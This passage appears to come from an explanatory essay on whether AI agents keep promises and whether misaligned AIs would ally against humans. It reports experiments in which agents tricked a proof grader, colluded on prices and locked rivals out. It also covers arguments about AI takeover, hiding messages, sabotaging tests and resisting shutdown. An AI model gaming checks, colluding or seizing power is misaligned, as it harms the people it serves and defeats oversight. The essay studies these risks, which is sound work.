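In some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, but the agents then reversed this and made a truce. These runs are the closest any of these experiments comes to a system in A's position giving back what it has taken. But the agents were copies of one model, and they had reason to think that a human in charge would eventually see what they had done. In one run, Mythos Preview considered locking the others out and noted that this might harm "real colleagues". Much of the conflict also came from a misunderstanding, which an explanation could resolve, but an explanation would not be enough if A and B understood each other perfectly and still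 wanted different things.

Anthropic's other experiments had mixed results. In one, three to eight agents played sellers that all paid the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched prices even when they could not communicate directly. A seller that undercut the rest would have been easy to spot and punish. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their payoffs.

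### Sanctions by peers

Agents can also respond to rule-breaking without a manager. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, gives an example. According to The Indian Express, the researchers set 100 agents to work on mathematical conjectures, gave them a shared message board and library, and barred them from tricking the program that graded their proofs. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to trick it, and the method spread through the library and private messages.

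Other agents objected without any human telling them to. They checked suspicious proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, made formal complaints and proposed fixes to the grading program. The boycotts resemble the milder defence in Diplomacy, where agents stopped dealing with an offender. But it is unclear how much the boycotts hurt the cheats, and the cheats had broken a rule set by the researchers rather than a promise to the other agents. The researchers propose adding graduated sanctions, which become more severe with repeated offences.

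Honest peers may influence an agent even if they cannot punish it. In Seyedin and colleagues' pool game, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent had a cooperation rate of 99.5% over 20 rounds without a manager. But in mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

Neither honest peers nor a boycott would restrain A once it could run the factories alone.

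### Unable or unwilling to betray

A model may keep a promise because it cannot work out how to gain by breaking it. In the three-player version of the joint project, Qwen3-30B, the most faithful model in Shi and colleagues' experiments, could usually have gained by breaking its promise without hurting the group. It did so in only 3% of all situations and missed the chance in 81%, while GPT-5 never missed such a chance. Qwen3-30B also didn't seem to follow a firm rule of honesty. When the researchers asked it the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 22% of situations, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more capable version might break more promises simply because it would be better at spotting chances to gain.

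Anthropic found that its newer models were better at recognising that the other agents had conflicting instructions and made peace more often, so greater ability does not always lead to more conflict. But the Mythos models were also quick to lock the others out, and Anthropic concludes that being more capable does not by itself make a model more cooperative. The abilities to plan a betrayal and to negotiate a truce may improve together, in which case a model's values and incentives would determine which it used.

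The experiments with language models did not require the kind of planning that a seizure of power would. A model could break its promise by choosing a smaller number or running a few commands. To seize power, A might have to hide its intentions for years, build up resources in secret and judge when B could no longer resist. If today's models never plan this way in a short game, they may be unwilling or unable to, or the game may give them nothing to plan for.

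### Habits from training and the incentives of the game

Instructions to maximise a payoff can make a model look more selfish than it would be without them. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by removing such instructions from their offers. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted the secret channel every time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted both tools less often. Eight other models, all open-weight, did not change their choices, so the instruction cannot be the main explanation for what they chose.

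A habit learned in training could help make commitments credible if it held when incentives changed. The evidence for such habits is mixed. DeepSeek V3's honesty in the pool game did not depend on who could see a punishment, but Claude's refusal of secret tools did not hold when the wording changed. Claude may have learned to refuse offers that sound unfair without learning to avoid the conduct itself.

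Seyedin and colleagues' figures only weakly support their further claim that honesty in these models behaves more like a response to incentives than a fixed trait. When punishment became anonymous, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok still kept more than 95% of their promises. The manager could still punish them, though, so the experiment changed what others could see more than what an agent would lose. A stronger test would be to remove punishment altogether partway through a game and check whether previously honest agents stayed honest.

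### Small payoffs and irreversible gains

The stakes in these games had little value to a model outside the game, so its behaviour could look worse or better than it would if the stakes were real. Bluffing is a normal part of many games, so a model might break a promise about tokens and still keep one that affected real people. But a model might also behave well because it suspects that researchers are watching. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a similar objection to an experiment in which AI models protected other models. Critics said the models might have recognised the setting as a simulation. Axios adds that Anthropic has found that its models can tell when someone is testing them.

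A more informative experiment would have several agents make their own promises and work together for many rounds, until one got the chance to take everything and permanently remove the others from the game. The researchers could vary the size of the prize, the chance of success and the usefulness of the other agents. If a model shared only when it needed the other agents, its earlier honesty probably came from dependence. If it also shared when it didn't need them, that would be some evidence of a habit that could survive a shift in power, provided that the model took the situation to be real.

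Even then, the researchers would need many trials. If an agent had the chance to seize everything in each of 120 runs and never did, its true betrayal rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That could be too high for B if the same model ran many systems that might all face the same opportunity.

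## Whether AI systems would ally with each other or deal with humans

Suppose several AI systems are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend, and each would get more of what it wants if humans lost power. They could seize power together and divide the gains, but each would have to trust the others to keep their promises. Any one of them could instead reveal the plan to humans in exchange for a promised reward, but it would then have to trust them to deliver it. People who study AI risk disagree about which promise such a system would find easier to believe. No experiment has settled this, because no system has yet faced the choice with real power at stake.

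### The case for dealing with humans

In the 2025 LessWrong exchange mentioned earlier, Tom Davidson asked why misaligned systems would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A plot among AI systems can fail if even one of them informs humans. Suppose ten systems take part and each has a 5% chance of informing. The chance that nobody informs is about 60% if they decide independently, but 95% if they are copies that all decide alike. Humans are therefore more likely to be warned when the systems differ.

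Davidson thought humans could also make more believable offers than AI systems, because they can negotiate openly and use legal institutions that they are already committed to upholding. AI systems that plan to break the law cannot ask a court to enforce an agreement on how to divide the gains.

The right kind of offer could be hard for the plotters to match, but an offer to a single system might not be. Suppose that the ten systems have a 40% chance of taking everything and get nothing if they fail. If they value resources in proportion to the amount, an equal share in the plot is worth 4% of everything to each system. Humans might offer one system 6% of everything to inform on the others. The other nine could keep it loyal by raising its share of the gains from 10% to just over 15%, and each would give up less than one percentage point of the gains.

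But humans could offer the same 6% to whichever system informed first, so they would pay only once. The plotters would then have to promise each of the ten systems more than 15%, which is impossible because the shares would total more than 150%. However they divided the gains, at least one system would expect no more than 4% and would do better by informing. This works only if the systems trust humans to pay and cannot bind one another to silence. If they thought humans were only 50% likely to pay, the reward would have to be above 8%.

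### The case for allying with each other

Lukas Finnveden supported offering deals to AI systems but did not expect deals to reliably prevent a takeover. He was most worried about systems that were far smarter than humans, widely used and wanted large amounts of resources. He thought these systems would probably find a way to communicate with each other, and that humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources. Even if such an offer would prevent a takeover, he thought there was less than a 50% chance that humans would make one.

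AI systems might also mishandle their deals, but Finnveden expected developers to keep making them smarter until they stopped making such mistakes. Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals, and that humans might well not be. He still thought humans could realistically make a credible offer, because a few people could do so without everyone else's agreement.

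Humans would also have to judge whether an informer was telling the truth, since a system could accuse an honest rival to claim the reward. One proposed method, called debate, has AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Finnveden doubted that it would keep working as systems became more capable. They may know things that humans can't check, and a long argument can contain an error that nobody can find. Davidson replied that some evidence might be easy to understand, such as a record of a system trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. Plotters could choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but he noted that this would limit their options.

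In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis argues against trying to keep control by setting misaligned systems against each other, for example by having them supervise one another. Advanced systems might still cooperate by inspecting each other's code, building a joint successor or hiding messages in ordinary text. If the best ways of reasoning are all alike, each system could predict what the others would decide, and they could coordinate without communicating. Humans could not take part in such bargains. Ruthenis finds these possibilities plausible but thinks the case for expecting an alliance doesn't depend on them, because powerful rivals have often combined against the weak by ordinary means.

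Ruthenis imagines a pre-industrial tribe that meets two rival colonial powers. A member of the tribe offers to help one power trap the other in exchange for protection. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. The power that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in other talks. Its rival becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rival makes that power a better offer, and the tribe loses even though neither power is loyal to the other. On this account, the powerful win because they can communicate with each other faster and in more detail, which gives them more chances to shape the bargain.

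Similarly, if humans offered A a reward for exposing B, A might use the offer to bargain for a larger share from B. A standing reward for the first informer would be harder to exploit this way, because any system could claim it. But the plotters could still revise their plans many times before humans finished considering one new offer.

### Partly aligned systems

A commenter objected that colonial history does not fit this story, because colonial powers competed fiercely and seldom cooperated. The commenter also thought that the choice of ally affected how different Native American peoples fared. Ruthenis replied by asking how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. Both may be right, since a weaker party can gain bargaining power from the rivalry between stronger powers and still end up much worse off than before those powers arrived.

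The same commenter doubted that every system would be completely misaligned. Systems that all care somewhat about humans have a natural basis for an alliance, while systems with unrelated goals may share only an opponent. The commenter compared the systems that care about humans to the Allies in the Second World War, who shared some commitment to democracy, and the misaligned systems to the Axis powers, who would probably have fought each other if they had won. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was one of the main Allies. Ruthenis conceded that the essay had not addressed the strongest argument of this type.

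Partly aligned systems would protect humans only if they had enough power and cared enough to give up what they could gain from a takeover. They would also have to recognise one another, and a misaligned system would have good reason to pose as one of them.

Another commenter thought that collusion would be much harder if developers ran AI systems as services that handled one request and then lost all memory of it. Such a system would have no information about who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. But many agents do not work this way. The agents in the Google DeepMind research swarm, for example, shared a message board and a library.

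### Trade under contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. Their model has two players, humans and AI systems, each acting as a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein assume that the AI systems have goals that conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically and are moderately powerful, meaning that they have some chance of defeating humans but would run a real risk in trying.

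Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who finds that a system has the wrong goals can shut it down or retrain it, and usually has good reason to. In the model, this counts as an attack by humans, and an attempt to disempower humans permanently counts as an attack by the system. The payoffs are a thousand times those of the opening game. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

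These numbers reflect four assumptions: an attacker can gain by taking what the other side would have used, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Both sides therefore attack. The threat of legal punishment doesn't prevent this, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would be too fragile a remedy. Humans could still make a system work for them, but they would have to leave it with something. The system would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans would prefer this to leaving the system alone only if they kept more than 3,000. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000, so both conditions hold if the system gets between 1,000 and 2,000. If the attack were worth only 3,999, no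 division would satisfy both sides. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because whatever it gives the system comes at their expense.

An enforceable contract not to fight is also impossible, because no court would be left to hear the case after a takeover. The proposal relies instead on small exchanges, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. Without a court, each exchange is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the opening game. If a court can enforce the contract, a party that breaks it must compensate the other, which leaves each with 2. Both parties keep the contract because doing so gives each of them 3.

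Each side could get 5,000 from a surprise attack, but an attack can happen only once. Trade earns each side 3 a round and can continue, so after 1,667 rounds each will have earned 5,001, more than from an attack. In the model, there is no known last round, and future rounds count as much as the present one.

Even then, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to attack does best by attacking too. If each side must choose at the start whether to attack or to keep trading, the confidence it needs in the other side to choose trade depends on how long trade would last.

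| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade to each side | Lowest chance that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights could create some of this confidence by showing AI systems that humans understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them.

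### Limits of the trade model

Only very patient parties can make up for giving less weight to the future by trading for more rounds, though Salib and Goldstein say that giving it less weight would generally just increase the number of rounds required. If the weight on the next round is *d*, all present and future trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Below that threshold, no number of rounds is enough unless the gains from each round grow. The threshold is equivalent to a yearly weight of about 0.80 if there is one round a day, which a fairly impatient party could meet, but 0.9994 if there is one round a year.

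In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned by trading. A real attacker might keep its earnings. It would then attack an unsuspecting partner if it expected fewer than 1,667 further rounds of trade, because those rounds would be worth less than the prize. Trade could also increase what a winner could take by making both sides richer.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to sell. But they think human work could stay valuable even to a system that does every job better, because the system has better uses for its own resources. In their example, a system wants to find prime numbers but is short of chips. Suppose repairing its servers would take 10 hours of chip time, but a human would do the repair in exchange for a vaccine design that takes 2 hours. Hiring the human leaves the system 8 more hours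 for finding primes.

If the system is short of electricity rather than chips, humans compete with it for electricity. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Even when the system is short of chips, their example shows only that it does better by trading with humans than by doing without them. A system that could seize human land and power stations might use them to run machines that replaced human workers. Whether it would gain from this depends on what it could produce alone and how much the fighting would destroy.

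They would not give AI systems rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Any of these rights could upset the balance of power, and the incentives could fail if a system could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. The model treats all AI systems as one player, so it cannot be used to tell whether separate systems would rather trade with humans or join forces against them.

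### Promises to a party that is no longer needed

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humans should not release an AI system in exchange for a share of the future. Once the system was superintelligent, humans could not punish it for keeping everything, and it would be unlikely to value promises for their own sake. Humans often keep promises even when cheating would benefit them, but on this view that habit is an accident of evolution. Natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a habit of keeping only the promises that help one's reputation. Training an AI system would be unlikely to produce the same dislike.

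The site's historical example is European powers breaking treaties with Native Americans and taking land they had promised to leave alone. This was in effect the last round of a repeated game, because the victims could no longer retaliate and reputational damage did not deter the Europeans. The site acknowledges that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that some rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. History shows that such betrayals are a serious risk but not inevitable.

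An AI system might sincerely want to bind itself to a deal with humans, for example if another, reckless developer were two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both the system and humanity. But humans could not tell whether its commitment would last, or whether it was lying or mistaken about what it would want later. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the humans to someone offered a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should accept only if they are more than 80% sure that the car works, and a seller who can spot gullible buyers will offer them the broken cars.

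AI systems might still need rules among themselves. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that law and compromise remain useful to AI systems as long as no single system is more powerful than all the rest. The coalition model partly supports this view. A weak system benefits from a rule against seizing property because it could be the next victim.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that such rules need not protect humans. AI systems could respect one another's property and still take what belongs to humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the important decisions. It predicts that humans would soon hold nearly all the power there despite those laws.

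Barnett's condition is therefore not enough to make humans safe. Humans would also need something to offer, some way to impose losses, or a legal system that AI systems could not change to exclude humans without endangering their own claims. If human and AI property depended on the same banks, registries and courts, a weaker AI system might oppose any attempt to strip humans of their rights. It would have less reason to do so if AI systems could build their own institutions.

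### Deals with early systems

The argument about broken promises applies most strongly when humans give something up first and an AI system has to keep its side of the deal later. But if a system exposes a plot today, humans get what they want immediately, and the system has to trust them to keep their side.

| Deal | Who acts first | Whose later promise matters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans release a system for a share of the future | Humans | The system's |
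| A system exposes a plot for a reward | The system | Humans' |
| An earlier AI system helps a later one take power | The earlier system | The later system's |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the last of these cases, in which an earlier AI system helps a later one in the hope of a reward. The earlier system might, for instance, sabotage tests that would have revealed the later system's goals. By the time the later system could give the reward, it would no longer need the help. The earlier system might by then be far weaker or no longer running, and it would have no way to punish the later one for withholding the reward.

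The site's reasons for distrusting a superintelligence's promises to humans also apply to its promises to earlier AI systems. An early system would struggle to predict a mind much more capable than its own, even its own successor's. If Anyone Builds It advises treating the smarter version of a system as a different person, and notes that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. An alliance between AI systems is therefore more plausible when they are about equally capable and can all inspect or harm one another. If the earlier and later systems shared a goal, the earlier one could help the later one without needing a promise.

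Humans could make their own offer more credible by paying part of the reward in advance, putting the rest under the control of an independent trustee, and building a public record of paying other systems. They could also start with small deals, since the site acknowledges that weaker AI systems may keep agreements. But in 2024, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer with no intention of paying. The site calls this wrong, and such false promises could also give later systems a reason to doubt human offers.

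Humans can deliver a reward later only if they are still in charge, and a later AI system can deliver one only if it has taken power. An early system that expects a takeover whatever it does would therefore see little value in a delayed reward from humans. It would have more reason to accept a human offer if its information could prevent the takeover, or if it could use the reward immediately.

### How capable the systems are and how much they want

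Some of the disagreement comes from considering different stages of AI development. Salib and Goldstein write about systems that could lose a war with humans, while the site is about a superintelligence that could not lose one. Their conclusions are compatible if trade and legal rights help for a time and then stop working. It would then matter whether humans could use that time to expose plots, learn to verify AI systems' goals or delay more dangerous systems.

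The sides also differ on how much each system values additional resources. Suppose again that joining a plot gives a system a 40% chance of a tenth of everything, and that humans offer it a guaranteed thousandth. If it values resources in proportion to the amount, it would need an offer of 4%, 40 times as much. But if a thousandth would let it achieve 90% of what it wants, it should take the deal, because the plot offers at most a 40% chance of achieving all of what it wants. It should accept even if it thought humans were only 50% likely to pay.

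Davidson said that humans would not have to offer an AI system a large fraction of future resources if it got less and less benefit from each additional amount. Finnveden suggested that such a system might accept a large bitcoin wallet. A few people could provide that without a government's help. A system without these diminishing benefits would demand a larger share than any small group could credibly promise.

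Nobody knows which kind of system training will produce, and a system might misstate what it wants to get better terms. But a single system that would be satisfied with a small reward could be enough to expose a plot it knew about. The plotters would therefore try to exclude such systems, but they could do so only if they could identify them.
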